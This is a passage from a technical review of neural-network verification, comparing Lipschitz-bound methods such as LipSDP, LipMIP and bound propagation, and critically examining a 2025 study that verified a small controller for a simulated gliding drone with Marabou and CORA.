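LipSDP sets up one inequality per hidden unit and searches for the weighted sum of these inequalities that gives the smallest bound. The search is a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which a certain matrix must have no positive eigenvalues. In Luo and colleagues' formulation, this matrix has a row for every input and every hidden unit, so it becomes very large for image classifiers. The biases cancel because the inequalities involve only changes in each unit's input and output. The bound therefore covers all inputs, but it gets no tighter when only a small region matters.

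### Cost and tightness compared

Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP's exact answers to measure the errors of other methods. One group of networks had three hidden layers of 20 units each and distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, with pixel changes of up to 0.1. The other group had ten inputs and 70 hidden units and used synthetic data over the whole unit cube. The times are for the digit networks.

| Method | Result | Time in seconds | Error, digits | Error, synthetic data |
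|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient at random points | lower bound | 0.33 | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | estimate | 20.6 | −37% | +28% |
| LipMIP | exact | 69.2 | 0 | 0 |
| LipMIP without whole-number constraints | upper bound | 0.23 | +39% | +362% |
| Fast-Lip (ranges of slopes) | upper bound | 0.002 | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP | upper bound | 20.6 | +114% | +39% |
| Product of layer norms | upper bound | under 0.001 | +213% | +997% |

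LipSDP gave the tightest upper bound on the synthetic data, but on the digits it was looser than Fast-Lip, which took about a ten-thousandth of the time. The size of the region probably explains much of this, because few units can switch when each pixel changes by at most 0.1, and that helps the methods that bound slopes within the region.

The exact values were also used to compare training methods on a synthetic dataset. L rose during training with every method. It ended higher with weight decay than with no regularisation, and single-step adversarial training was the most effective at keeping it down. Hoffman and colleagues found lower Jacobian norms with weight decay, but the two results are compatible because those norms were averages over images and L is a maximum over a region. A lower average norm is therefore not evidence of a lower L.

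### How large a network the tools can handle

Jordan and Dimakis did not expect exact computation to be practical for networks with millions of parameters. In their 2026 survey, Luo and colleagues still describe LipMIP and LipSDP as needing considerably more computation than the alternatives. Bound propagation can handle larger networks. Han and Kim applied it to image classifiers with up to 17 million parameters, allowing pixel changes of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 0.1 on MNIST. They ran out of memory fewer than ten times, and they attribute these failures to the large number of undecided ReLUs in the biggest network.

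Han and Kim had adapted these networks to make them easier to verify. They identified ReLUs that were often undecided and strongly influenced the next layer, replaced them with straight lines with learnable slopes, and continued adversarial training. A straight line has one known slope, so it adds no uncertainty to the bound. They report that this reduced the local Lipschitz constant to about the level of networks trained specifically for certification.

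They also claim that replacing an undecided ReLU with a line of slope at most 1 never increases L. This is true of the interval bound if the slope is also at least 0, because the ReLU's range of possible slopes, [0, 1], shrinks to a single number within it. But the replacement can increase L itself. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is zero everywhere, but replacing the second ReLU with 0.5x gives slopes of 0.5 and −0.5, so L increases.

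The figure of 17 million therefore doesn't show that a verifier could handle any network of that size. Networks with a built-in limit, such as LipNeXt, don't need the search and have reached two billion parameters.

### Verifying a gliding drone

In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) had difficulty verifying even a tiny network. The network controls a simulated drone by shifting the drone's centre of mass. The drone is a few centimetres across and modelled on the gliding seed of the Javan cucumber. It should follow a straight line that descends one unit for every unit it moves forward.

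The controller has six inputs (two velocities, rotation rate, pitch angle and two position coordinates), 11 ReLUs in three hidden layers, and one output. The team trained it to imitate a conventional controller, using 216 decisions from nine simulated flights. They then trained a second version for Lipschitz robustness. For each training example, a gradient attack searched nearby inputs for the one that changed the output most. The training loss included the largest resulting ratio of output change to input change.

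Ideally, the team would have proved that from any starting state the drone eventually comes within a distance y* of the line and stays there, but no available tool could do this. Marabou, the verifier they used for the network, does not support the differential equations that describe the flight. CORA, which computes the states a moving system can reach, does not support unlimited time. They therefore used Marabou to check the controller alone and CORA to check a flight of limited duration.

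The controller had to satisfy four properties for all inputs within the ranges of the training data. The first two rows of the table show the smallest y* at which the proof succeeded, so lower is better. The last column is for networks trained with a loss derived from the property.

| Situation | Required command | Ordinary training | Lipschitz training | Property training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
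| At least y* above the line | pitch down | 46 | 30 | 27 and 30 |
| At least y* below the line | pitch up | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Within y* of the line, at a medium pitch angle | stay close to neutral | failed | failed | – |
| Up to y* above the line, moving fast and pitching down quickly | pitch up | passed | passed | passed |

Training helped with only the first property. The guarantee for that property applies only when the drone is at least 27 units above the line, while the training flights covered about 41 units horizontally. Kessler and colleagues say the band around the line is too wide to be useful in practice.

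### The drone's robustness property

A fifth property limits the controller's sensitivity near each training input. Strict Lipschitz robustness requires the formula to include the distance the input has moved, but the team could not include it. They instead set a fixed limit of L*/ε on the output change for any perturbation that changes each input by less than ε, which is standard robustness with δ = L*/ε.

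The team's property is also far weaker than strict Lipschitz robustness. When L* and ε are both 0.01, the strict version with L = L* allows the output to change by at most 0.0001, while the team's version allows a change of 1. A smaller ε makes the team's property easier to satisfy because the inputs vary less and the output may vary more.

Both networks passed at every training input whenever the allowed change was at least 1, meaning L* was at least ε. The table shows the share of training inputs that passed at the stricter settings.

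| Allowed output change | ε | L* | Ordinary training | Lipschitz training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 96.1% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | timed out | 92.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 17.0% | 23.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | timed out | 13.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | timed out | 0% |

Kessler and colleagues call the improvement marginal. Oddly, the pass rate depends heavily on the allowed output change and hardly at all on ε. If steep slopes caused the failures, reducing ε tenfold should have removed many of them. For the ordinary network, the pass rate at an allowed change of 0.1 even fell slightly when ε was reduced, which is impossible if both tests covered the same inputs. Timeouts may have left different inputs in each test.

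The published code suggests another explanation. It takes the unperturbed output from a file of training outputs. If this file contains the conventional controller's decisions, the test also counts the network's prediction errors, which do not shrink with ε.

The timeouts are striking for a network with only 11 ReLUs. Marabou could not evaluate the same network twice within one property, so the team put two copies side by side in one file. This doubled the number of ReLUs and raised the number of conceivable on-off patterns from about 2,000 to about 4 million.

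### The drone's flight

In the CORA test, the drone started at a height between 1.43 and 4.29, with the other five inputs fixed. The controller with Lipschitz training provably brought it within 2 units of the line after 20 seconds. For the ordinary controller, CORA's computed set of reachable states extended beyond this distance. CORA deliberately overestimates this set, so the result does not prove that the drone would end up more than 2 units away. Kessler and colleagues add that the two controllers may differ in how well they learned the task.

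To get any result, the team had to simplify the flight equations, split the range of starting heights, and use time steps of 0.01 seconds. Some calculations still took more than eight hours. When several inputs varied at the start, the computed set grew uncontrollably. CORA also requires unscaled inputs, so the team had to add the scaling to the network as extra layers.

### What a proof leaves open

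A stable output can still be wrong. Kessler and colleagues assumed that their networks controlled the drone reasonably well, but the properties they checked with Marabou do not guarantee that they do. A controller that always returns 0.187, the value that separates "pitch up" from "pitch down", would satisfy all five properties at every threshold without steering.

The perturbations covered by the proof may also differ from those the model meets in use. The drone's flight model has two dimensions and no turbulence, so the proof does not cover a gust of wind. A proof for pixel changes of up to 2/255 does not cover an image that is three brightness levels lighter throughout, although most people would not notice the difference.

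Finally, the proof may assume more precise arithmetic than the computer uses. Wurm's results, for example, apply to networks that compute with real numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1, so hardware that adds numbers in a different order can produce a different output from the same weights. Murray's counterexamples to verified certificates, described earlier, show that such errors can make a certified guarantee fail.

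To keep an interval bound valid, the verifier must round the lower end of each range down and the upper end up. The proof must also allow for rounding when the network runs. Storing the weights in fewer bits after the proof creates a different network, which needs a new proof.
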